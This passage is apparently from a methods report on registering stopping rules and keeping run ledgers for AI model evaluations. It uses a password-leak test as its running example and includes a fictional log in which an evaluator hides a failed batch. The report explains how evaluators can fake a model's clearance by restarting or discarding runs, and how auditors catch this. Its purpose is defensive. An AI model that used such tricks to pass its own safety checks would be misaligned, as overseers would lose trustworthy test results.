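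The first claim is that the model has no serious weakness, meaning that it reaches a minimum score on every type of input that makes up at least a stated share of its use. The auditor bets against this claim. If the minimum is a 90% success rate and the auditor bets that the chosen type of input has a 50% success rate, each failure multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each success multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Three failures in six trials raise the wealth from 1 to about 21, which is enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. The auditor can switch to another type of input after any trial. In the experiments of Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 trials.

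The auditor must choose a type of input and then draw a case of that type at random. Repeating one prompt already known to fail would not count unless that prompt made up a large enough share of the model's use.

The second claim is that the auditor's strategy will find a weakness within a stated budget. Rejecting this claim means only that the model has passed this particular audit. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that if the budget is large enough and the strategy would eventually find any weakness that exists, passing shows the model has no serious weakness. They warn against drawing that conclusion from a weak auditor. The statistical guarantee limits the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for an auditor who never thinks of the right test.

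### Starting several streams

Confidence sequences and e-values let an evaluator stop one stream of data at any time, but they do not prevent the evaluator from starting several streams and reporting only the best. Five independent streams, each with a 5% error rate, have a 22.6% chance of at least one false clearance, the same as five tests on fresh data.

An evaluator who discloses all the streams can correct for this by averaging their wealth, which remains valid even if the streams are related. If one of five streams reaches 20 and the others have lost nearly everything, the average is about 4, and the model does not clear. That one stream would have to reach about 100 to bring the average up to 20. But the correction requires knowing how many streams were run, and the successful stream's record does not show this.

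In the password test, an evaluator will be strongly tempted to start again after a leak. If the model leaks on the first trial, the wealth falls to 0.1 and the model then needs 56 clean trials to clear, while a new stream needs only 32. An evaluator who restarts after every leak will eventually clear a model that leaks in 10% of trials, after an average of 281 trials. The report would show 32 clean trials and a wealth of 21, as it would for an honest evaluation of a good model.

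## Recording the rule and every run

An evaluator who restarts after every leak can report a series without leaks, because readers see only the last series. To prevent this, the evaluator registers the rule before the first trial and keeps a run ledger of every trial that anyone started, including those that failed and those the evaluator discarded. Readers need the registration to tell which rule applied to the reported series, and the ledger to tell whether that series was the only one.

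### What to fix before the first trial

The registration should fix every choice that could change the verdict if made later. This includes the batch sizes, the results that lead to more trials, the cap on trials, the final criterion and the test settings. Some settings that look trivial have large effects.

The grader is one of the details a plan needs to specify. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) scored the same answers to school mathematics questions with different filters for finding the final answer in each reply. Accuracy was 23.2% with one filter and 56.6% with another. The stricter filter rejected correct answers in which the model had written a dollar sign before the number. If a plan lists "accuracy" as the measure but names no filter, the evaluator can still pick either figure.

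Token limits and how requests are sent also belong in the record. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, studied panels of AI judges that score text against a rubric. In a cost pilot, a limit of 64 tokens cut off 9 of 90 outputs from one judge because its reasoning used up the tokens. Han and Kim also found that one provider ignored a required output format when requests were sent in bulk. In a controlled test, the outputs of all 20 single requests followed the format, but none of the outputs of the 20 bulk requests did.

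Even an exact model name may not identify what was tested, since several companies can host the same open model. In *Visible but Not Avoided*, Chen, Chen and Vong (2026) tested whether models that improve software step by step propose changes that have already failed. A routing service sent the requests to different hosts. In one condition, one model repeated a rejected proposal in 26 of 33 valid replies from one host and in 47 of 85 from another. Chance or differences between the requests may explain part of that gap, but Chen and colleagues could examine it only because they had logged the host of every call.

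For the rule of 20 trials and then 40, a complete entry can fit on one page. The details below are invented, apart from the rule and its error rates:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to clear the model for use. Clearing it would be a mistake if it leaks the password in 10% of trials or more |
| Model | Exact version and host, with the host's default sampling settings |
| Tasks and order | The 60 different prompts in the attached file, one run each, shuffled with seed 4127. The first 20 form the first batch |
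| Prompt and budget | System prompt attached. At most 2,000 output tokens per trial |
| Grader | Attached script, version 1.2, with its definition of a leak |
| First batch | 20 trials. No leak: clears. Two or more: does not clear. Exactly one: run the second batch |
| Second batch | 40 trials. The model clears only if none leaks |
| Cap | 60 valid trials, all by 30 November. Complete each batch before judging it |
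| Invalid trials | Only a server error before any reply. Repeat the same prompt, with at most three repeats in all |
| Any other case | Does not clear. This includes an unfinished batch and a change of model version |
| Error rates | With independent trials, 12.6% of models that leak in 10% of trials clear, and 92.8% of those that leak in 1% |
| Analysis | Counts for each batch, and the adjusted 95% interval with a clean first batch ranked first |
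| Reporting | Publish the verdict, the ledger and any amendments within 30 days, whatever the result |
| Already seen | 12 trials of an earlier version, used to write the grader. None of this version |

The last field matters because evaluators have usually seen some results before they write a plan. Singh had seen the results of two small trial comparisons before writing one part of the study's plan. The plan named both, and Singh left all 99 results from those two pairs of models out of the headline figures.

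### Four cells, then four more

Singh's study, published in August 2026, also contains a registered escalation rule and a full record of its use. It compared GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that compress language models by storing their parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Both methods use a small sample of text to limit the damage from compression. Singh asked whether a different random sample could change which method scored higher.

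The plan paired each of four models with each of two benchmarks, MMLU (a general-knowledge test) and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), making eight cells. In each cell, Singh compressed the model with both methods using five random seeds. For each seed, both methods received the same 128 passages of text, so neither could do better because it had easier passages.

For each cell, Singh recorded whether the ranking reversed, meaning that GPTQ scored higher than AWQ with one seed and lower with another. Singh also recorded whether the seed variation reached the method gap, meaning that at least one method's scores varied across seeds by at least as much as the difference between the two methods' averages.

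The rule for the hypothesis covered all eight cells. Singh would report the hypothesis as supported if the ranking reversed in at least three cells, or if seed variation equaled or exceeded the gap in at least four. Singh would report it as disconfirmed if the ranking reversed in at most one cell and seed variation was below half the gap in at least six. Any other result would be inconclusive.

Singh ran the four cells with the two smallest models first. On 15 July 2026, before any of their scores existed, Singh froze the condition for running the other four. The ranking had to reverse in at least one of the first four cells, or seed variation had to be at least as large as the gap in at least two. Results from elsewhere in the project could not count towards this condition. If the study stopped at four cells, Singh would describe them and report the hypothesis as undecided. The plan distinguished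 "undecided" from "inconclusive", which was a possible verdict on all eight cells.

Software confirmed that every expected file was present before anyone read the first scores. The ranking had reversed in two of the four cells, and in three cells the variation between seeds was at least as large as the gap, so both conditions for escalation were met. On 23 July, the same day, Singh signed a decision record that listed the measurements for each cell, the thresholds and the decision to continue. Singh drew no conclusion about the hypothesis in it. Singh wrote the record before the other four cells existed, so their results could not influence the stated reason for continuing.

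Singh signed a second record on 26 July, after applying the eight-cell rule once:

| Model and benchmark | Stage | Gap between methods | Largest seed variation | Ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | First | 1.2 points | 4.1 points | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | First | 9.7 | 3.3 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | First | 3.1 | 6.4 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | First | 1.8 | 3.4 | Yes |
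| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Second | 0.6 | 1.6 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Second | 0.6 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Second | 1.7 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Second | 1.3 | 3.3 | Yes |

The ranking reversed in five of the eight cells, and variation between seeds was at least as large as the gap in seven. Either count was enough to support the hypothesis.

Stopping after four cells could not have produced a false claim of support, because Singh could claim support only under the eight-cell rule. The first stage could end the study but could not relax the final criterion. Stopping early could, however, have caused Singh to miss a real effect if the two smaller models had been stable and the larger ones had not.

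The design also made a negative verdict hard to reach. If the ranking had held in all four of the first cells and the seeds had hardly mattered, the study would have stopped and reported the hypothesis as undecided, even though this would have been the strongest possible early evidence against it. The study could disconfirm the hypothesis only if the first four cells were unstable enough to continue and nearly all the others were clearly stable. An evaluator who wants the option of reporting a negative finding should give the first stage its own criterion for one, as the password rule does with two leaks.

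The verdict is based on a count, without a significance test, and reversals are easy to get with five seeds. If each seed were equally likely to favour either method, all five would agree only one time in 16. The reversals therefore show that a single compression run can give the wrong winner, but not that the two methods are equally good. When Singh resampled seeds and questions, the ranking of the five-seed averages changed less than 5% of the time in six of the eight cells.

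Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where Singh used only 1,000 questions and the gap between methods was mostly too small to measure reliably. The MMLU evidence is stronger because each cell had 14,042 questions. In all four MMLU cells, seed variation was at least as large as the gap between methods, which was enough to reach the verdict without GSM8K.

### Changing the plan with dated amendments

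An amendment keeps the original text and adds the new wording, the date, the reason and which results the evaluator had seen. Singh made one after the uncompressed reference models failed a preliminary check, recalculating the check's limits before reading any of the first-stage scores. Since nobody had seen how the compressed models scored, the new limits could not have favoured a particular outcome.

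Another amendment came after results were public. A separate part of the study checked published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Singh planned to test whether each evaluation was large enough to support equivalence within 2 percentage points, or within the claim's own margin if it stated one. None of the claims stated a margin, but Singh treated the largest difference that each source had reported as its margin, which made the test much harsher.

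The number of evaluations that were too small rose from one to five. It fell to four after another ruling, and that figure was public for ten days. An amendment on 31 July withdrew this reading, and the count returned to one of the 11 claims Singh could assess. Registration did not prevent the mistake, because Singh found room for interpretation in the registered sentence. But the original wording was still available to resolve the dispute, and the amendment listed each count in order.

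Software can also implement a registered rule incorrectly. Singh's plan required the software to try earlier results if the latest ones for a pair of models were unusable. The software skipped this step, and 11 pairs dropped out of the analysis. An independent recalculation revealed this fault and a second one, and correcting both increased the number of analysed comparisons by 44%. Singh had seen results by then and disclosed this. The plan already required the missing step, so Singh had little freedom to choose a convenient correction.

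A budget cap should be defined as precisely as a threshold. Chen and colleagues registered a limit of $1.00 for one experiment, but their software checked it only before each run of 30 steps. The calls cost about ten times what they had expected, and total spending had reached $1.20 by the end of the third run. They amended the plan to cut the comparison from 60 model states to 30, raise the limit to $1.75 and have the software check it before every call. In the amendment, they also said that they had seen summary counts from the runs but had not begun the comparison. A cap on trials should likewise specify whether it counts trials started or completed, and when the software checks it.

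Under an escalation rule, an amendment is most sensitive between the two batches, because the evaluator has seen the first results and may know whether a more lenient rule would help clear the model. An amendment made then should include a new calculation showing that the false-clearance rate has not risen.

### Four ways to fix the date

A registration is useful only if readers can believe its date. Evaluators have four common ways to establish one:

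| Method | Who can confirm the date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| External registry | The registry | Whether trials had already taken place |
| Public commit | The hosting service, or anyone who copied the files at the time | When the evaluator wrote the commit, if it was private at first |
| Hashed manifest | Whoever received or published the hash | The date, if the evaluator kept the hash private |
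| Local file | Only the evaluator | Whether the evaluator changed the file or its date |

An external registry is the easiest to defend, because someone with no stake in the result records when the rule was submitted. On AsPredicted, which Thomas and colleagues used, researchers answer eight short questions, and the site stores the answers with a timestamp.

Singh used commits, which are saved states of a set of files in the version-control system Git. Git calculates each commit's identifier from the files and the previous commit, so altering an old plan or reordering the commits changes every later identifier. The date is less reliable, because Git copies it from the author's computer, where the author can set it to anything. A commit has an independent date only once it reaches a server or another person. Singh lists identifiers for four of the six dated entries in the study's timeline,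 including the one with the escalation rule, but not for the first registration, which defined the grid of cells on 11 July.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The usual method, SHA-256, gives 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely. Before the evaluation began, Han and Kim hashed a manifest listing their six versions of the rubric, the judges' settings, the sample and the order of submission. They extracted the human ratings for the evaluation only after sealing the manifest. They also committed the hypotheses and tests under a version-control tag, and acknowledge that this is self-registration.

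Hashing suits evaluators who have to keep their tasks secret. They can publish the fingerprint before testing and reveal the file later, or show it only to an auditor. If the file is short enough to guess, they should add a random string to it before hashing. They should also publish the whole fingerprint. Han and Kim's paper gives only the first eight characters, and a desktop computer could find an altered file with the same eight in minutes, after about 4.3 billion attempts on average.

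Chen and colleagues kept their registrations as local files. Each one states the hypothesis, the result that would refute it, the main measure, the exclusions, the stopping rule and the budget. The timestamps come from the team's own computer, and the team acknowledges that it deposited nothing with an outside registry. In one round, the first paid call came 14 seconds after the registration. That gap would be natural if a script started once the plan was final, but readers have to trust the computer's clock.

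An evaluator can combine these methods by hashing the complete package, including secret prompts and the grader's code, and entering the resulting 64-character hash in an external registry along with the public part of the rule. This takes a few minutes and gives every file an independent date.

### Registering for a model that is not yet out

A registration date recorded by an outside party does not rule out earlier trials. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by registering for the next model to be released. Their registration of 25 March 2026 covered mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that appeared on the model marketplace OpenRouter after that date. It excluded small and special-purpose versions. The first model to qualify was Grok 4.20.

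The difficult part is defining which model counts. If the definition is loose, a researcher can skip an inconvenient release and wait for another. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the eligible model families and adding limits that anyone can check, such as a price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan should also cover what happens if a provider launches a new family. In their template, researchers set the share of unusable outputs at which they will abandon a model and move to the next. Without a fixed share, a researcher could use a few formatting errors as an excuse to drop a model that gave an unwanted result.

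Outside evaluators can use the same approach for a series of models. They could register the password rule, prompts and grader for the first version of a product released after a given date, then apply the rule on release day. The verdict would apply to the version they wanted to judge, which avoids the main drawback of waiting for another model.

The developer gains much less from such a registration, because its staff can run a model for months before the public can. The same applies to an evaluator with early access. Both have to register before they first get access to that version, and they should record when that access began.

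### The run ledger

The ledger has one row for every trial started. Each row needs a number, the start time, the model version and host, the task, the batch, the outcome, the tokens used and the cost. If the evaluator discards the trial, the row also gives the reason and who made that decision. Software should write the row before it sends the request and complete it afterwards. Otherwise, a crash or someone stopping a run that is going badly can leave the trial out of the record.

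Chen and colleagues released a ledger of this kind, with the raw replies. It includes a round that they had to abandon after 179 of about 2,484 planned calls, when a shared account reached its spending limit. They did not analyse those calls, but they released the replies and counted the $0.029 cost. They then registered a new round on fresh data. The spending on their registered experiments, including the abandoned round, adds up to $4.88, which matches the total they report for all paid calls. Recording the cost of every call also lets an auditor check the ledger against the provider's bill.

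Repeated requests need their own rows in the log. During Han and Kim's evaluation, the controlling program stopped without explanation, and they resubmitted one batch of 100 requests. They logged the date and the reason: the first submission did not appear in the provider's records. Another 100 requests could hardly have changed the result of a study with almost 130,000, but an unexplained second submission could determine the result of a password test with only 20 trials.

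### What evaluation software can log

Software can record most of this automatically. Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, logs each evaluation's model, task, settings, scores, token counts and any errors. It also supports early stopping, in which a routine supplied by the evaluator can cancel a trial before it starts. The log then lists the cancelled trial and the reason.

For the password rule, the evaluator could schedule all 60 trials and have the routine cancel the last 40 unless exactly one of the first 20 leaked. A reader of the log could then tell 40 trials that the rule had cancelled from 40 that someone had run and deleted. Inspect normally runs many trials at once, so the evaluator must make sure the first batch finishes before the second begins. Starting the batches as separate evaluations is safer, provided the ledger links them.

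With optstop, the reason for stopping affects how readers should interpret the estimate. If optstop stopped because the interval was barely narrowing, the estimate is less precise than planned, and readers could not tell this from the words "stopped early" alone. The ledger should therefore record the reason, the interval's width at that point and the number of unused trials.

A major weakness of software logs is that a person can delete a whole file. Someone who receives one complete log can't tell from it whether four others were deleted. Numbering the evaluations in sequence makes a missing one visible, as long as the software assigns the numbers and the evaluator cannot reset them. Sending each log, as it is written, to storage where the evaluator can add files but cannot remove them is even better.

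## Auditing whether the rule was followed

Records protect readers only if somebody checks them against the rule. The auditor, who may be a colleague, a client or a regulator, needs the registration, the ledger, the raw outputs and the model provider's records. Most of the work is matching times and counts, so the auditor doesn't need to repeat the evaluation.

### A fictional log with a replaced batch

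The following log is invented. At 09:00 on 2 November, an evaluator registered the rule of 20 trials and then 40 with an outside registry. The evaluator then ran three evaluations through a commercial provider:

| Evaluation | Started | Prompts | Leaks | In the published ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November, 10:00 | 1–20 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 3 November, 14:00 | 1–20 | 1 | Yes, as the first batch |
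| 3 | 4 November, 09:00 | 21–60 | 0 | Yes, as the second batch |

The test should have ended after evaluation 1, because a model with two leaks in the first 20 trials does not clear. Instead, the evaluator decided something must have gone wrong, repeated the batch, and left evaluation 1 out of the ledger. The model cleared with a published result of one leak in 60 trials, but the full record was three leaks in 80. An evaluator who restarts once whenever the first batch has two or more leaks clears a model with a 10% leak rate 20.2% of the time, compared with 12.6% under the registered rule.

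### The checks, in order

The auditor checks the dates first, because the other checks are pointless if the plan was written after the results. The registry's timestamp must be earlier than the first request in the provider's records. A timestamp that is only earlier than publication is not enough. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, describes its registration as time-stamped before its preprint went online. Researchers usually finish their analysis before posting a preprint, so that order does not show whether the plan came before the data. In the fictional log, the registration is dated one day before the first trial, so the auditor finds no problem with the dates.

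A valid registration date does not rule out earlier, unrecorded trials. *PREP-Eval*, a 2026 protocol for AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, calls registering a finished study "post-registration". It suggests that reviewers can discourage this by asking for changes to the plan, since the finished study would no longer match the revised version. This works best when trials are expensive. If a reviewer asks for five different prompts in the password test, the evaluator can rerun it for pennies, so the request would do little to discourage post-registration.

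Next, the auditor counts the leaks in the trials that had finished by the time of each decision and applies the rule to that count. The auditor also checks that the second batch started only after the grader had scored all of the first. The published ledger passes these checks too. It shows that one leak in 20 trials led to 40 more trials, as the rule requires.

The third check compares the ledger with the provider's logs or bill. Suppose the evaluator sent 20 prompts, left those requests out of the ledger, and four hours later sent the same prompts again as the published first batch. The provider would charge for 80 requests, but the ledger would list 60. The bill would show only that 20 requests are unexplained. Logs that include times and contents would also show the earlier run.

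The evaluator might reply that those requests were for debugging. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to tag each log as a debugging, development or final run, and to adjust their set-up on tasks other than those used for the reported result. A tag written before the run and a separate set of prompts would support this explanation, but evaluation 1 had neither. The comparison also requires an account that the evaluator uses for nothing else, because 20 extra requests are obvious beside 60 but not beside 100,000.

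The auditor then checks that the plan allows the reason given for each discarded trial. The auditor should also look for the same fault among the kept trials, because an evaluator who discards a trial with a leak for having a garbled reply must also discard clean trials with garbled replies. The published ledger lists no exclusions, so this check would not reveal the replaced batch. If the evaluator had listed evaluation 1 as discarded, the auditor would have rejected the reason, because the plan allowed at most three repeats in all, and only after a server error before any reply.

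To check an amendment, the auditor compares the results the evaluator claims to have seen with the trials that had finished by the amendment's date. There are no amendments in this case. If the evaluator had amended the rule at noon on 3 November to allow a fresh first batch, the amendment would have had to disclose two leaks.

Finally, the auditor runs the registered grader on the raw outputs and applies the registered analysis. The result, one leak in 60 trials, clears the model, which matches the published verdict. Using a different version of the grader or answer key can change the result. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) compared retrained versions of two methods for extracting facts from documents. On one measure, one method was clearly ahead under the original answer key, but the two were statistically tied when the same answers were scored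 against a revised key.

Five of the six checks missed the replaced batch. Only the provider's records revealed it, because the evaluator could not edit them.

### Warning signs

A reader who has only the published report must rely on indirect signs, all of which can have innocent explanations.

An unexpected sample size can show that the rule was not followed. Under the registered rule, a completed evaluation has either 20 or 60 trials, so a total of 47 means that someone departed from the plan or did not finish. If no plan was registered, the reader can check whether the evaluator stopped just as the result became favourable. Suppose a report gives one leak in 46 trials, which is the smallest sample that can rule out a 10% leak rate at the 5% level despite one leak. The evaluator may have planned 46 trials for that reason, or may have kept going after the leak until the result passed, and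 a dated plan would show which.

Gaps in run numbers are another sign. The fictional ledger, for example, begins with evaluation 2. Crashes and test runs also leave gaps, but a complete ledger has a row for each of them.

A habit of extending only after unwelcome results is easier to spot across several evaluations than in one. Suppose an evaluator has made six unplanned extensions, all after unwelcome results. If half of all results were unwelcome and the evaluator's decisions to extend didn't depend on the results, all six would follow unwelcome results one time in 64.

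An extension of this kind can be legitimate when it makes a model less likely to be judged safe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, includes an example in which the evaluator generates up to three more responses to questions with low scores. If the best response counts, a model with a 30% chance of success per response succeeds on 76% of questions within four responses. This suits a test of the most a model can do, because the extra attempts can only make the model look more dangerous.

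When an organisation uses one rule for many models, an auditor can also check how often its evaluations escalate. Under the 20-then-40 rule, the chance of escalation is highest at a 5% leak rate, where it is 37.7%. If an evaluator secretly replaces every first batch that has two or more leaks, 69% of evaluations of models with a 10% leak rate will escalate. An auditor who finds 14 escalations in 20 evaluations should ask for the provider's logs, since honest use of the rule would produce at least that many less than 1% of the time.

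### How many amendments are too many

A long list of amendments may mean that an evaluator was careful or that the plan no longer limited anything. Lu and colleagues registered their study of scoring rules and published an archive with 147 timestamped amendments. An auditor who spent ten minutes on each would need about three working days to read them.

Lu and colleagues are open about which findings came from the original plan. They label the reversal under the revised answer key as exploratory. They also disclose that they froze the plan before developing their recommended method, which combines results from several scoring rules, and before choosing the 0.10 margin within which they call that method equivalent to the best single scoring rule. They kept registered predictions that turned out to be wrong, and they report that one registered criterion failed in a test with three AI judges.

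A registration constrains a claim as long as the data could still count against the claim as worded beforehand. The failed predictions show that parts of the plan still did this. The equivalence claim is much less protected, because a researcher who chooses the equivalence margin late may already know how large the difference is. Disclosing the late choice alerts readers to this problem but does not restore the constraint.

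The number of amendments is a poor measure of how much harm they do. Changing the final criterion after the first batch can decide the verdict, while any number of corrections to file names would be harmless. Even seven late choices, each between two options, allow 128 different analyses. Readers can see from a dated list of amendments which analysis the evaluator chose, but not how many others the evaluator tried.

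An auditor can set aside amendments that came before any relevant result and those that could not have affected the verdict. For each of the others, the auditor applies the rule as it stood before the change and compares the result with the verdict under the amended rule. If the two match, the amendment did not decide the verdict. If they differ, the evaluator should report the amended verdict as exploratory and run fresh trials under the amended plan. The registration can also limit amendments, for example by stating that the model does not pass if anyone relaxes the criterion after the first batch.

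### Trials that nobody outside can see

A developer testing its own model on its own computers controls all the records, which is the main limit on any audit. Its staff can run the first batch five times and publish only one run, and there will be no bill from an outside company showing the other four. An auditor who inspects the computers is unlikely to notice 80 short trials among millions of requests. Long agent runs are harder to hide because they use much more computing time.

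Readers can seldom compare a developer's result with anyone else's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in set-up may explain many of these gaps, but this is hard to check because 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result.

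Three remedies make hidden trials harder or less useful:

| Remedy | What the developer can still do | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator runs the deciding batch | Practise on similar tasks or submit several versions | Access to the model, outside staff and a possible delay to release |
| An outsider releases the tasks or random seed after registration | Run the released tasks several times and keep one result | New tasks for each evaluation, or a large secret pool |
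| Secure hardware signs a log of each run | Run trials on computers outside the scheme | Suitable hardware, engineering work and outside access to confidential systems |

The password test needs a compulsory batch run by an outsider. If the outsider ran only the second stage, a developer could repeat the first batch in private until it was clean, and a clean first batch clears the model without a second stage. If the outsider always runs 40 trials and allows no leaks, a model with a 10% leak rate clears at most 1.5% of the time, whatever the developer did beforehand. But a model with a 1% leak rate also clears less often, at most 66.9% of the time.

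Under a better rule, the outsider disregards the developer's trials and clears the model if it leaks at most once in 40 outside trials. This rule clears models with a 10% leak rate 8.0% of the time and models with a 1% leak rate 93.9% of the time, both better than under the 20-then-40 rule. It requires 40 outside trials for every model, while the original rule averages about 27 trials for a good one. The outsider must also count resubmissions, or the developer can keep sending slightly different versions until one passes.

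NIST has started a programme to test submitted models on data that their developers have not seen. It will first focus on large models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. Developers lose most of the benefit of secret trial runs when they control neither the tasks nor the official runs.

GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* also proposes withholding tasks. An administrator chooses the tests and prevents the developer from running them until it has predicted how its model will perform. If the predictions are poor, a regulator could require more thorough testing.

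The protection weakens once the developer has the tasks and runs the trials itself. Releasing a random seed after registration stops the developer from choosing easy prompts, but the developer can still rerun the same prompts to seek a better result, because a model's responses can vary. A tight deadline helps little when 20 trials take seconds. Even if each agent run takes ten hours, a developer with 100 machines could complete five batches of 20 at once and report the best.

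In a signed computing log, also called an attested log, a protected part of a computer records which program and model the computer ran. The operator can't alter the log without invalidating the signature, so an auditor can confirm that the reported trials took place as described. To show that no other trials took place, the logs would have to cover every computer that could run the model, including any that staff could copy it to.

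### What current standards ask for

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion about a model's risk. For full credit, developers must also state whether they registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Taken literally, this requirement would also be met by a developer that answers "no". Developers may change a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change.

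In one of the standard's sample passages, a fictional developer tells the British and American government testing institutes in advance that meeting three of five conditions would lead to a higher risk rating. This fixes how the developer will interpret the results but leaves open how many times it may run each test. To get full credit on a separate criterion, a developer must report an uncertainty measure and the number of runs behind each statistic. No criterion in the summary checklist covers when to stop or add runs. The standard also lets developers withhold sensitive details if they show them to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. An auditor could use the same arrangement to check secret prompts.

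NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. Manifund's *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a funding page for a project that promotes fixing criteria in advance, says the draft compares this practice to scientific pre-registration. The international network also refers readers to the draft for more detail on a group of settings that includes the number of trials. NIST's announcement doesn't mention repeated runs or stopping rules, but it is too brief to establish whether the full draft has a stopping rule.

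The network's own guide gives more practical advice on repeated runs. It advises evaluators to run several trials per task, record the number in the configuration, and consider a small trial run first. If they find a fault, they should document it and decide whether to rerun the affected part. The guide defines pre-registration and calls it best practice, but only in its list of terms. It has no rule for stopping or for adding trials after an unclear result, and no limit on reruns.

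That omission matters because the network also advises evaluators to check that early results fall within the expected range. An evaluator who expects no leaks will search for faults after a leak but may not after a clean batch. The guide's main protection is to keep the final tasks separate. It suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting the set-up, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. Once the final run has begun, the evaluator in the fictional log could still cite the advice on faults to justify repeating the first batch. The plan therefore needs its own definition of a fault and limit on reruns.

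Carro and colleagues point out that earlier recommendations, including those of McCaslin and colleagues, give few details on how to carry out pre-registration. In their own six-phase protocol, evaluators submit the plan to a time-stamped repository, privately or publicly, at step 3.2. Evaluators may depart from the plan as long as they can explain the departures clearly, which they do in the final report at step 6.4. They may also repeat the cycle, using the results of one evaluation to set new goals for another.

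The protocol's main text has no stopping rule and no procedure for adding trials after an ambiguous result, but evaluators can include both in the sampling strategy they define in advance. At step 4.2, they verify that the data follow that strategy. If it includes the escalation rule, the cap and the treatment of invalid trials, they can use this step to check whether they followed the rule. Carro and colleagues consider the full protocol a poor fit for very short timelines and for routine evaluations with settled methods. An organisation that applies the password rule to many models could instead register the rule once and add a short dated entry for each model.
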